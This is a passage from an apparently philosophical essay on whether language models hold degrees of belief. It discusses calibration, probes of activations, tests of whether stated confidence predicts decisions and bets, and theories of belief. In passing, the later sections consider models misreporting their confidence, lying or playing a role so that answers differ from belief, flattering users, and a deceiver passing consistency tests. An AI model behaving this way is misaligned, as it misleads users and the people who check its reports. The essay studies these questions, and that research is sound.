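They may instead mean that the model's answering policy is calibrated, so that the confidence it states matches how often it is right. For instance, it might output "I'm 70% sure" only with the kinds of answers it gets right 70% of the time. A simple rule could achieve this, such as attaching "70%" to every sum with three-digit numbers.

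A model's policy for expressing confidence can be badly calibrated even if its probabilities are well calibrated. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes a model that assigns a 70% probability to each of its answers to fifty questions and gets 35 right, but states all fifty without qualification. The probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but the user never sees them. *MetaFaith* (2025) reports a similar mismatch in actual models. Without instructions to express uncertainty, they often answered decisively even when they were very uncertain by the paper's measure.

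Finally, researchers may mean that the model's own confidence is calibrated. On this reading, the model has a credence in each claim and, for example, 70% of the claims in which its credence is 0.7 are true. Only this reading presupposes a determinate credence. For the divided model, Rowbottom could test each conditional credence separately, whereas Schwitzgebel would deny that there is a single figure to test. Calling a model overconfident in this sense also presupposes a determinate credence, since a model cannot be too confident of something without being confident of it to some degree.

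None of the three claims presupposes outright belief. Someone who has a credence of 0.5 in heads before every toss of a fair coin is well calibrated, although she has no outright belief about which way any toss will land.

### Averaging a divided model

Suppose a researcher gives the divided model 100 statements, half of them true. The model assigns every statement a probability of 0.95 in one framing and 0.05 in the other. The researcher then averages the two probabilities for each statement.

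| | Forecast | ECE | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First framing | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.2025 | 0.25 | 0.4525 |
| Second framing | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.2025 | 0.25 | 0.4525 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In each framing, the model's forecasts are off by 0.45, but the averaged forecast is perfectly calibrated. The average is also more useful. Someone who trusted the 0.95 might pay 90 cents per statement for a ticket worth $1 if the statement is true, spending $90 to collect $50. Relying on the average would have kept her from doing this. But 0.5 is wrong as a description of the model's confidence in both framings, and the uncertain model would produce the same bottom row.

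The perfect score also depends on which statements the researcher chose. If 80 of the 100 were true, the average would be off by 0.3 and the 0.95 by only 0.15, even though the model would be the same.

A model can also be divided about particular statements but perfectly calibrated in each framing. Suppose another model gives 0.9 to 50 of the statements in each framing, 45 of them true, and 0.1 to the other 50, 5 of them true. Its ECE is 0 in each framing, but it rates 5 true statements as unlikely and 5 false ones as likely. If none of these 10 mistakes occurs in both framings, the model gives 20 statements 0.9 in one framing and 0.1 in the other.

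In this case, averaging makes the calibration worse. The 20 disputed statements get 0.5, and half of them are true, so those forecasts are calibrated. But the 40 statements that get 0.9 in both framings are all true, and the 40 that get 0.1 are all false, so the averaged forecasts have an ECE of 0.08. The researcher can find the division only by comparing the model's figures for each statement across framings, which calibration scores don't do.

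### A probe on a forecasting model

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model's stated confidence with a probe of its activations. The model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which its developers had trained to forecast news events. One question was where a rapper charged with a terror offence would have their first court hearing. Most prompts included several news articles. The model reasoned in writing, gave a short answer and stated the probability that its answer was correct. Another language model judged whether each answer matched what had happened.

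The researchers trained probes on one attempt at each training question to predict whether the forecaster's answer would be correct, rather than whether a statement was true. They tried every layer, several points in the written reasoning and three ways of combining activations from different parts of the text. The main test used ten attempts at each of 302 questions. They seem to have chosen their preferred probe partly by its results on these same questions, which may make it look slightly better than it is.

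| Questions | ECE of probe | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Sky Sports | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| Al Jazeera | 0.140 | 0.178 |

The probe's advantage was smaller in the last two rows, which come from outside sources that differed from the training questions in theme and format. On the main test, the probe and the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.756 and 0.758. Unlike the probe, the model overstated its chances of being right when it gave figures above 0.5. Answers with a stated probability of about 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at about 0.75 only 44%.

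Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model's overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". On this reading, the model has a well-calibrated degree of confidence in each answer and misstates it. But the probe may simply predict the model's errors better than the model's stated confidence does.

One reason for doubt is that the probe learned from a record of right and wrong answers, whereas the comparison used the model's stated figures uncorrected. Someone who had never looked inside the model could use a similar record to replace 0.93 with 0.70 and 0.75 with 0.44. The order of the figures would stay the same, so the AUC would still be 0.758, but the ECE would fall. The lower ECE wouldn't show that the model had been 70% confident when it stated 0.93.

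Sarfati and colleagues tried a correction of this kind on competition mathematics, using a model trained to state calibrated confidence. The corrected figures had an expected calibration error of 0.125, lower than the probe's 0.143, although the probe was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Researchers had already found in 2023 that better calibration explains much of probes' advantage over models' outputs.

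Another reason is that a probe can predict errors from the difficulty of the question. The forecaster was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles contained the answer and about 30% when they didn't, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting whether the answer was there. Probes that read the activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, already had an AUC of about 0.76. This could be because the model's confidence forms early, but the activations might also reflect how easy the question is.

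If probes mostly detect how difficult a question is, another model's activations should work almost as well as the model's own. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with three models of similar size, though not on forecasting. They trained probes to predict whether one model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model given the same question. On the full tests, the other models' activations worked about as well for all three models in mathematics and for two of the three on factual questions.

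But the models usually succeeded or failed together, so a probe could predict one model's success from signs of another's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that only one model answered correctly. On these factual questions, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5%, but in mathematics they had none. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the factual advantage comes from each model retrieving its own memories. Signs of successful retrieval might be part of a model's confidence, but they could also help a probe predict errors without the model using them.

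The best evidence for Sarfati and colleagues' reading is that when they removed a real article or inserted a misleading one, the score of a similar probe moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 84% of cases. The probe was therefore responding to more than a fixed property of the question. However, a probe that merely predicted errors should also respond to these changes, because losing a relevant article makes a wrong answer more likely.

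*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* fitted one set of weights to a model's activations to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. In the model shown in most detail, the two sets of weights were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. The paper takes this to mean that the model knows when it is likely to be wrong but fails to report it.

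The result fits equally well with the view that the two sets of weights pick out different quantities, neither a distorted version of the other. It is also weaker evidence of separation than it looks, because perpendicular weights can still give strongly correlated predictions if the activations they use tend to rise and fall together.

There is also some reason to count the stated figure as the model's confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that activations just after a model's answer explained a further 38% of the variance in its stated confidence, beyond what the answer's token probabilities explained. The stated figure therefore has a basis inside the model and isn't just an inaccurate copy of the token probabilities. A lower ECE can't show which of the two numbers is the model's confidence, because ECE measures only how closely each number matches how often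 the model is right.

### Measuring a credence and eliciting a number

Keeling and Street distinguish measuring a model's credence from eliciting a probability that has useful properties, such as calibration. A developer who wants to warn users about doubtful answers needs only calibrated probabilities, whether or not they reflect any credence. But Keeling and Street point out that researchers in this field often say they want models to be honest about their internal states, which requires the probabilities to correspond to something in the model.

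The difference matters for Sarfati and colleagues' proposal to train models to state the probe's estimate as their own confidence. This would make the model more honest if the probe has found the model's confidence. If the probe is only a good predictor of errors, the model would learn to report a statistical estimate as if it were its own confidence. Its reports could be equally well calibrated in both cases.

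Keeling and Street also give a reason not to assume that a successful probe has found anything like belief. If a model had desires about propositions, and those desires happened to be stronger when the propositions were true, a probe could predict truth from the desires. With the right training, the probe's scores might even be calibrated.

Lin and colleagues had already noted that calibration is compatible with a kind of dishonesty, because a model could imitate a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs. They thought this unlikely in their own experiments, in which they trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. GPT-3 was much worse than most people at multiplication, so copying their confidence would have made it badly calibrated.

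This is a good reason to doubt that GPT-3 was imitating people, but it might still have learned rules about its own record. The training encouraged this because Lin and colleagues labelled each answer with GPT-3's accuracy on questions of that type. They acknowledge that an easy answer like "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low-confidence label because GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong. They did exclude some simple rules, such as one based on the size of the numbers. A model that learned its success rate for each type of question would have a calibrated answering policy but need not have a credence in each answer.

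Lin and colleagues then tested GPT-3 on unfamiliar types of question, using a measure much like ECE. They compared it with a constant forecast, the single number that had done best in training. On questions with several correct answers, GPT-3's average gap was 16.4 percentage points and the constant's was 31.1. On multiplication and division, the constant did better, with a gap of 8.5 points against GPT-3's 19.0.

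In another test, GPT-3 expressed its confidence with one of five labels, each standing for a range of probabilities. It did slightly better when the labels were meaningless names than when they were words such as "lowest" and "medium". GPT-3 could therefore learn to use such a scale from examples, without relying on the ordinary meanings of the words. After training like this, a well-calibrated "medium" might mean only that answers of that type are right about half the time.

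## Whether one degree of belief predicts a model's answers and choices

We learn more about a model from its stated probability if that probability also fits the model's choices. Suppose a model gives a patient a 10% chance of having kidney disease. If it recommends a test when told to test anyone with at least a 5% chance, but not when the threshold is 20%, then 10% fits both choices as well as its stated answer. If the model had merely learned to give that figure for a type of question, its choices might not fit it.

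Interpretationists hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test whether such predictions succeed for language models, without taking a side on interpretationism. Wilder explains in *do llms have beliefs* that accurate prediction alone would not be enough, because a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs. The number that predicts the system's responses should also be related to them as a rational agent's degree of belief would be.

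### Sixteen responses to each case

Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases in each of three domains, and each case concerns a yes-or-no fact that the prompt leaves uncertain. In the medical domain, the model reads a patient's profile from a US health survey, and the question is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the game domain, it reads part of a game of Werewolf and has to judge whether a certain player is secretly a werewolf. The scientific domain consists of survey experiments, and the question is whether one condition produced a higher average result than another.

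Three of the sixteen prompts for each case ask how likely the fact is. The model answers with a number from 0 to 1, one of five ranges, or one of five phrases from "Very unlikely" to "Very likely". The other thirteen ask for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these gives no further guidance, and the remaining twelve express four probability thresholds (one third, 20%, 10% and 5%) in three ways each. For the threshold of one third, a prompt may tell the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%, say that missing a case is twice as bad as screening a healthy person, or offer a bet that gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. Someone who cares only about the average payoff should say yes to all three if her credence is above one third and no if it is below.

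To connect these responses, Smolin and Wilder assume that a model has one latent degree of belief, z, in each case. For each decision prompt, the chance that the model says yes (a = 1) follows the formula

logit Pr(a = 1) = α + β·logit(z), where logit(z) = log[z/(1 − z)].

The values of α and β are the same for every case but can differ between prompts. β must be positive, so a higher z always makes a yes more likely. Yes and no are equally likely when logit(z) = −α/β. The value of z that solves this equation is the threshold the model actually uses, and β determines how sharply the model switches from no to yes around it. If that threshold is one third and z is 0.5, the model says yes 67% of the time when β is 1 and 89% of the time when β is 3.

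The numerical report varies randomly around z, which puts z on the scale of probabilities. Smolin and Wilder also assume that the sixteen responses vary independently once z is fixed. So if high reports tend to go with accepted bets, differences in z have to account for the connection.

### How well the number predicts

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, and set aside a fifth of the cases for testing. In each test case, they inferred z from the three reports and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the reports. For the more capable models, the concordance index was about 0.8 to 0.95. Like the AUC, this index is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. The predictions also accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variance in these models' responses,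 but they were much less accurate for the weaker models.

A single numerical report was nearly as informative as all the other responses together. For the best models, it achieved over 90% of the other responses' improvement in concordance over the 0.5 that guessing gives. For example, if the other responses gave a concordance of 0.92 and the report gave 0.88, the share would be 0.38/0.42, or about 90%.

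Smolin and Wilder also predicted responses to kinds of prompt that they had left out of the fitting. They fitted a single α and β to two of the three ways of expressing a threshold and predicted decisions for the third, or fitted them to two domains and predicted decisions in the third. For the most capable models, the AUC stayed close to 1 and the predictions explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variance. This makes it less likely that a model's reports predict its decisions only because both depend on the patient's profile, for example because the model tends both to report higher probabilities for older patients and to screen them. Separate habits for each kind of prompt would be unlikely to agree this closely about a threshold expressed in a new way.

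One would expect these results if a model had a single credence in each case. On Schwitzgebel's account, the dispositions that go with a belief weaken together as confidence falls, and here the reports, bets and screening decisions vary together from case to case. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a skeptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything.

### What a divided model would do instead

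In-between belief would show up as prediction errors that depend on the type of task. Suppose a model's three reports about a patient fit a z of 0.9, but its decisions fit a z of 0.2. The table shows the chance of a yes at each threshold for three values of z, assuming β is 3 and the model follows the threshold in the prompt.

| Threshold in the prompt | z = 0.2 | z = 0.5 | z = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
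| 5% | 0.99 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.92 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |
| 33.3% | 0.11 | 0.89 | above 0.99 |

If the model's choices matched its reports, it would say yes to all twelve decisions with a threshold. If they fit a degree of belief of 0.2 instead, it would refuse four or five on average, nearly all at the two higher thresholds. A single refusal could be a random slip. To show that the model was divided, the refusals would have to recur when a researcher repeated the prompts. The reports would also have to agree with one another, and so would the choices. Rowbottom could still say that the model had two credences, one for each type of task. *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* similarly pairs questions about words with questions about deeds, but it covers opinions and values rather than degrees of confidence.

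Smolin and Wilder came close to testing for this pattern when they added a second latent number. They let decisions depend on both numbers, while the numerical report still varied around the first. If a model used one number for reports and another for choices, and the gap between them varied from case to case, the second latent number should have improved the predictions. It made almost no difference for any of the nine models in any domain. This is good evidence that models don't often use different numbers for reports and choices on questions of this kind.

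A single degree of belief could still account for both a model's reports and its choices if the gap between them were constant. Suppose a model always acted as if the odds were 36 times lower than it reported, so that a report of 0.9 went with choices suited to 0.2. The order of the cases would be the same, so the concordance would stay high, and α would account for the difference. The gap would still appear in the fitted thresholds. A model told to screen patients with at least a 33.3% chance of disease would screen only those whose chance it reported as above about 95%.

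Weaker models departed from the thresholds in their prompts, and by different amounts when the same question was framed in equivalent ways. They often said yes only at a higher z when the prompt described a bet. These framing effects were largely absent in the strongest models. Even where the effects were large, they are weak evidence of in-between belief because, as Smolin and Wilder point out, risk aversion could explain some of them. A person who dislikes gambling may turn down a favourable bet on rain without being any less confident that it will rain.

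### Divisions that the averages could hide

A model could be divided about a few propositions and still get a high concordance. Suppose a model accepts a bet on 50 of the 100 patients in a test set and declines it on the other 50. Its reports are highest for five of the patients it declined, but otherwise they rank every accepted patient above every declined one. Then 250 of the 2,500 pairs of an accepted and a declined patient are in the wrong order, so the concordance is 0.90. A model with a little random variation in every case could get the same score. The second latent number might not help much either, because the fit is an average over all the cases and five of them have little influence on it.

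The thresholds are all one third or lower, so choices that fit a credence of 0.5 look almost the same as choices that fit 0.9. A model that reported 0.9 but otherwise acted as if its credence were 0.5 would be hard to detect from those twelve decisions.

Another limitation is that any reader of the prompts would be uncertain about the facts in question, and a middling credence is often the right response to a short medical profile. Ellen, by contrast, is divided about a rule to which she already knows counterexamples, though she seldom thinks of them. The prompts about kidney disease also always mention the disease and ask the model to reason before it answers. Ellen might answer sixteen explicit questions about her rule consistently, because her division appears when she is speaking Spanish and not thinking about the rule. Similarly, a model might be consistent whenever a prompt raises a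 question but inconsistent in a task that depends on the answer without mentioning the question.

Smolin and Wilder kept only the cases in which they could read all sixteen of a model's answers. This removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B, but less than 1% of the cases in any domain for the two GPT-5.6 models, so the results for the most capable models are unlikely to depend on this exclusion.

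### Bets against stated confidence

In an earlier study, *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found much less agreement between reports and choices. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They measured a model's confidence either by asking for a probability or by comparing the token probabilities of "T" and "F". They then gave the model $100, told it the market's probability and asked it to bet.

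To maximize its average winnings, a model should stake all its money on the side it considers more probable than the market does. To maximize the average logarithm of its money, it should stake a smaller share. If its credence p in "Yes" is above the market's probability m, the share to bet on "Yes" is (p − m)/(1 − m). For a credence of 0.554 and a market probability of 0.454, this is 18.3%.

The models bet on the side favoured by their stated or token-based confidence at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. When the goal was logarithmic, most models' bets were further from the best bets, on average, than betting nothing would have been. The stronger models could do the arithmetic, since GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly on a fair coin. Although a model's bets often went against its measured confidence, the side it chose under one goal had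 a correlation of around 90% with the side it chose under the other.

This is part of the pattern that a divided model would produce, but a simple habit could also explain it. A model that always backed the market's favourite would bet the same way under both goals, whatever its confidence. A researcher could separate the two explanations by changing the market's probability without changing the question. Suppose a ticket that pays $1 if the answer is "Yes" is priced at 30 cents in one trial and 70 cents in another. A model whose choices reflected a credence of 0.2 in "Yes" would bet on "No" at both prices, while a model that backed favourites would bet on "No" at 30 cents and on "Yes" at 70.

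The market's probability is also evidence, and the model receives it only when it bets. A sensible forecaster with a credence of 0.7 might lower it to 0.6 on learning that the market's probability is 0.45. Her credence would still be above the market's, so she should still bet on "Yes". Updating on the market therefore explains smaller bets better than it explains bets on "No".

Pal and colleagues also gave the models trivia questions with a search tool to use when unsure, and in another test told them that their answers were wrong. Models generally searched less and defended their answers more when they were more confident, but the relationship was only moderate and sometimes close to zero. Good calibration was not a reliable sign of consistency either. The correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17 across the tests, although estimates based on seven models are very imprecise.

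The conflict with Smolin and Wilder probably comes partly from the choice of models. Their strongest models are newer, and they found that coherence generally rose with capability. But model choice can't explain the whole conflict, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models in Pal and colleagues' tests. The standards also differ. Smolin and Wilder fit each model's threshold from its behavior, whereas Pal and colleagues take the market's probability as the correct point to switch sides. A model whose bets rose steadily with its reports but switched at the wrong point could do well on Smolin and Wilder's main test and badly on Pal and colleagues'.

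*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) also found a more favourable result with a more forgiving standard. Models decided whether to take on contracts that they might fail to complete. Their decisions were approximately rational given the chances of success they had reported, assuming only that they preferred more money to less. Every model tested was overconfident in its reports, so a model can act consistently on a confidence that is too high.

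### Decisions that reveal more than the report

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, make no assumptions about a model's preferences. They used four medical tasks (heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children), with 200 cases each and five repetitions. The models were Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning. In one conversation, a model reported the probability that a patient had a condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision.

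If a model's reported probability reflects everything it has learned about a patient's condition, its diagnosis should add no information about that condition. Suppose a model reports a 0.3 probability of illness for each of 100 patients, then diagnoses 40 of them as ill and 60 as healthy. If 18 of the 40 and 12 of the 60 are actually ill, the reported probabilities are perfectly calibrated, since 30 of the 100 are ill. But the rate of illness is 45% in the first group and 20% in the second, so the diagnoses contain information about illness that the reported probabilities don't.

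All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, and recalibrating the reports didn't solve the problem. But the failures were mostly small for the stronger models. Adding the decision to the report reduced the error in predicting a patient's condition by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15% for Llama. Yamin and colleagues also tested the requirement that higher reports move a model toward actions that make more sense if the patient is ill. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly met it, and only Llama on the fever task clearly violated it.

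A model can fail the first test and still have a single credence. It might have credences of 0.35 and 0.25 in two patients' illnesses and report both as 0.3, or its reports might vary randomly around its credence. Its decisions could then reflect differences in credence that don't appear in its reports. Smolin and Wilder's approach allows for this because it treats the numerical report as a noisy measurement of z. When they took z, rather than the report, as given, the decisions of highly capable models provided little further information about the true outcome. By their measure, the average violation was below 5% of the outcome's overall frequency.

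That comparison somewhat favors z, because Smolin and Wilder inferred z from all sixteen responses, including the decision they were testing. The two studies also measure violations differently, so their percentages aren't comparable. Still, both studies' results are consistent with capable models having something like a credence that they report imperfectly.

Passing both of Yamin and colleagues' tests would show only that a model's reports and decisions could have come from a roughly rational agent with the credence the model reports. The model might still lack that credence, because a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

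Yamin and colleagues tested whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another as well as with its decisions. If a model gives a patient a 40% chance of being a smoker, and puts the chance of illness at 50% for smokers and 20% for others, it should put the patient's overall chance of illness at 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32. The models usually departed from this rule more than a statistical method trained on the true frequencies did, and doing well on the decision tests didn't guarantee doing well on this one. So a model's probabilities can contradict one another, as Roshini's do on Rowbottom's reading, and still guide what it does.

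### How confidence responds to evidence

A credence should also change in the right way when new information arrives. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o questions with different kinds of evidence and recorded their average confidence in their answers. Supporting evidence was the evidence that came with the original question. Conflicting evidence replaced the supporting sentences with misleading ones, while mixed evidence kept them and added some misleading ones. Irrelevant evidence came from another question.

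| | None | Supporting | Irrelevant | Conflicting | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, science | 0.851 | 0.943 | 0.714 | 0.827 | 0.945 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, arithmetic | 0.740 | 0.998 | 0.765 | 0.931 | 0.949 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.915 | 0.933 | 0.878 | 0.866 | 0.926 |

Supporting evidence raised confidence, as it should. But on science questions, irrelevant evidence lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence more than conflicting evidence did. On arithmetic, conflicting evidence raised the model's confidence from 0.740 to 0.931 while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%.

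Changes of answer may partly explain why the arithmetic result looks irrational, since the figures give the model's confidence in whichever answer it chose. If misleading evidence persuades a model to switch answers, its confidence in the first answer may fall even though the recorded figure rises. To test how a credence responds to evidence, a researcher would have to ask about the same proposition before and after presenting the evidence. The fall in confidence after irrelevant evidence is harder to justify, though the model may have changed its answer there too, since accuracy on the science questions dropped from 67% to 53%.

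Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured how far a model's updates depart from what Bayes's theorem requires given the model's own probabilities. They found that some ways of having a model use evidence led to nearly Bayesian updates, while with others the model seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb. Surprisingly, the rules of thumb often worked better on the task.

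For example, suppose a model starts with a credence of 0.5 that a patient is sick, and its stated estimate is that a symptom is four times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one. If the patient has the symptom, Bayes's theorem requires a new credence of 0.8. But if the symptom is in fact only twice as likely, the correct figure is 0.67, and a model that moved to 0.7 would be incoherent but more accurate than one that moved to 0.8. Chen and colleagues similarly conclude that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world are wrong.

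A model can therefore update poorly without being divided. It could move to the wrong figure after each piece of evidence and then use that figure consistently in its reports and choices. One number would still fit its responses well in Smolin and Wilder's test, which compares responses to the same information and doesn't measure whether the model arrived at its credence correctly.

### Differences between instances of one model

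When researchers collect a model's report and its decision in separate conversations, as Yamin and colleagues did, the two may disagree because the model reasoned differently each time. An instance is a model together with the text in its current context. Two instances of the same model can reason differently and reach different conclusions even from the same prompt, so a mismatch between them need not mean that either instance has conflicting degrees of belief.

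Smolin and Wilder examined this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, using 30 cases per domain. For each case, they had each model write five separate pieces of reasoning without committing to a number, then continued each piece five times, asking for a probability. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning, and the rest came from differences between answers that followed the same piece.

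This figure is a share of the variation, so it doesn't show how large the differences were. If the probabilities for a patient had a standard deviation of only 0.04, reasoning that accounted for half the variance would contribute a standard deviation of about 0.03, and the model could still have nearly the same credence every time.

For each case, Smolin and Wilder also gave all sixteen prompts after each of 20 pieces of reasoning. Reports and decisions usually predicted each other better, sometimes much better, when they followed the same piece of reasoning. They still predicted each other to some extent when they followed different pieces, which suggests that instances of one model tend to have similar beliefs. A credence inferred from many conversations therefore partly summarizes how the model tends to reason, and a particular instance may have a different credence.

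*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) finds a similar contrast in probabilistic coherence. Probabilities collected in different conversations often broke basic rules, such as the requirement that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1, but stronger models were mostly coherent within a single conversation. One explanation is that each conversation has its own fairly coherent set of credences. Another is that a model's earlier answers are in its context, so it can make later ones match. For example, after giving rain a probability of 0.7, it can subtract that from 1 to get 0.3 for no rain.

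However, a model's earlier answers don't always keep its later ones steady. In *From Drift to Coherence*, a model answers the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, and its probabilities drift during the early answers even though it has received no new evidence. Asking for many reports in one conversation could therefore change the confidence a researcher is trying to measure.

Smolin and Wilder's branching method avoids both problems if each prompt gets its own copy of the same reasoning. If, across many such copies, a model's reports about a proposition kept fitting a degree of belief of 0.9 while its choices kept fitting 0.2, the division would lie within each instance's dispositions, not just between instances.

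## How to read a confident answer beside a probe score of one half

Suppose a language model states without hedging that all Spanish nouns ending in -a are feminine, while a truth probe gives the statement a score of 0.5. Concluding that the model is unsure despite its confident answer assumes that the probe is a better guide to the model's opinion than the answer is. Whether an internal measurement could be a better guide depends partly on what belief is.

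### Belief as a surface pattern

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel argues that facts about belief lie entirely on the surface, a view he calls superficialism. On his version, whether someone believes p depends only on her dispositions to speak, act, reason and feel. Her brain states and low-level cognitive architecture matter only because they support those dispositions. An alien with nothing like a human brain would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it recoiled from them, bought them only as a joke and thought less of anyone who wore them. A creature with human architecture but none of these tendencies would not believe it.

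If this is right, a probe score is at most evidence of a model's dispositions. If a brain scan result usually went with extraversion, it would be a reason to expect someone to enjoy parties, but years of watching her enjoy them would be much stronger evidence. If a model usually hedges about statements that score near 0.5, the score is a reason to expect hedging in situations that nobody has tried. But the firm answer directly shows one of the relevant dispositions.

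One answer is only a small part of the pattern. Schwitzgebel gives five rough conditions for a language model to believe* p, where the asterisk means that the term doesn't imply consciousness. The model consistently affirms p, or something similar, when asked directly. It often does so when p is relevant to something else it is writing. It rarely denies p or what plainly follows from it, or claims not to know. When p and its other beliefs* plainly imply a further claim that matters to its answer, it commonly states that claim or enters a state that makes the claim easier to state later. These tendencies are fairly stable unless the model receives evidence against p.

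The divided model may well correctly answer direct questions about the rule, but it breaks the rule when it writes *el viejo anarquista*. A probe could help check whether a model enters a state that leads to further conclusions, although that state is relevant because of the text it leads to, not because of its place in the network.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He judged that models of the time did not generally meet his conditions for belief*, though they did well on common knowledge such as the capital of France. He doesn't expect a sharp line between belief* and "wobbly responding".

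On his account, full belief also involves conscious experience, so a system without any would be at best a borderline believer. But this would apply equally to its belief that Paris is in France and its belief about Spanish nouns, so it can't explain why a probe gives one statement 0.99 and the other 0.5. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out that most theories of belief don't require experience. They argue that if advanced aliens made contact, we could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs while doubting that they were conscious.

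### Representations and interpretations

Representationalists give internal measurements a larger role, because if a belief is a stored representation with the right effects on the rest of the system, a probe could in principle detect the belief itself. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain why a probe's accuracy would not be enough to show that it had done so. They use the example of Othello-GPT, a language model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes could tell from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%. But the activations might have recorded only the moves, and a probe that had learned the rules of the game could have worked out the board from those. To rule this out, researchers edited the activations that the probes relied on, and the model's predicted moves changed accordingly.

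The same worry applies to truth probes. A model's activations might record that a sentence is about grammar and contains the word "all". If a probe had learned that sweeping claims about grammar are usually false, it could give the Spanish rule a low score even if the model had no view about that rule.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider a stricter requirement, that a model tag sentences as true or false and use the tags to produce its output, but they don't settle whether models do this. They also doubt that a representation counts as a belief if it doesn't guide behavior stably across prompts. So even a representationalist would want to know what else the model does before trusting a score of 0.5 over its answer.

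Interpretationists attribute beliefs based on behavior, so they give probes no direct role. But a model's behavior can change with the wording of a prompt, which Goldstein and Levinstein regard as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs. Or a model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say things it does not believe when doing so serves that goal.

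If each conversation involves a separate agent, a model can affirm the Spanish rule in one conversation and break it in another without any single agent being divided. This explanation doesn't cover a model that does both in the same conversation. If the model is trying to please, its firm answer may be a lie, but the interpretationist then has to find a goal that also explains its other answers.

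The theories disagree clearly only about an odd case. Suppose a model had an internal number at 0.5 for the rule, but stated the rule, applied it to every noun and bet heavily on it in every setting. A superficialist who set consciousness aside would say that the model believed the rule. A representationalist could call the number a credence only if it affected behavior the way a credence does, and this model behaves as a confident believer would. On any of these views, the researcher needs more evidence than one answer and one probe score.

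### Four explanations of the mismatch

The probe may be uninformative about this statement, perhaps because the statement is unlike its training examples or because the probe reads the wrong part of the text. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites work showing that signals of truthfulness are concentrated in the tokens that give the exact answer. A useful check is to compare the score with that of a rival answer. When *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) accounted for question difficulty, activations from early in a model's reasoning added little to predictions across questions, but they still separated two answers to the same question. If a probe gave the Spanish rule 0.5 and its denial 0.1, it would favour the rule, whatever the 0.5 meant by itself.

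Another possibility is that the model has a middling credence and speaks too firmly. High token probabilities are not enough to make an answer confident, because a model can be very likely to write "I don't know". *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that models gave high probability to refusals, among other texts. The average probability per token was about 0.90 for correct answers and 0.86 for incorrect ones, with a large overlap between the two.

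How firmly a model answers may also differ from how likely it says the answer is to be true. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) has models rate both how likely an answer is to be correct and how firmly they could defend it, then subtracts the first rating from the second. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model that rated the Spanish rule 0.5 for truth and 0.9 for defensibility would have a gap of 0.4. This gap would be consistent with overconfident speech, but the paper warns that the ratings do not directly establish an internal belief, or even show that the model would keep defending its answer when challenged.

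The model's dispositions may instead be divided, so that it typically gives this firm answer under only one framing. Or it may have a settled belief that the rule is false, but affirm the rule because it is lying or playing a role. Lying and role-play can both be called "pretence", since in each the model has a reason to give an answer that differs from its belief.

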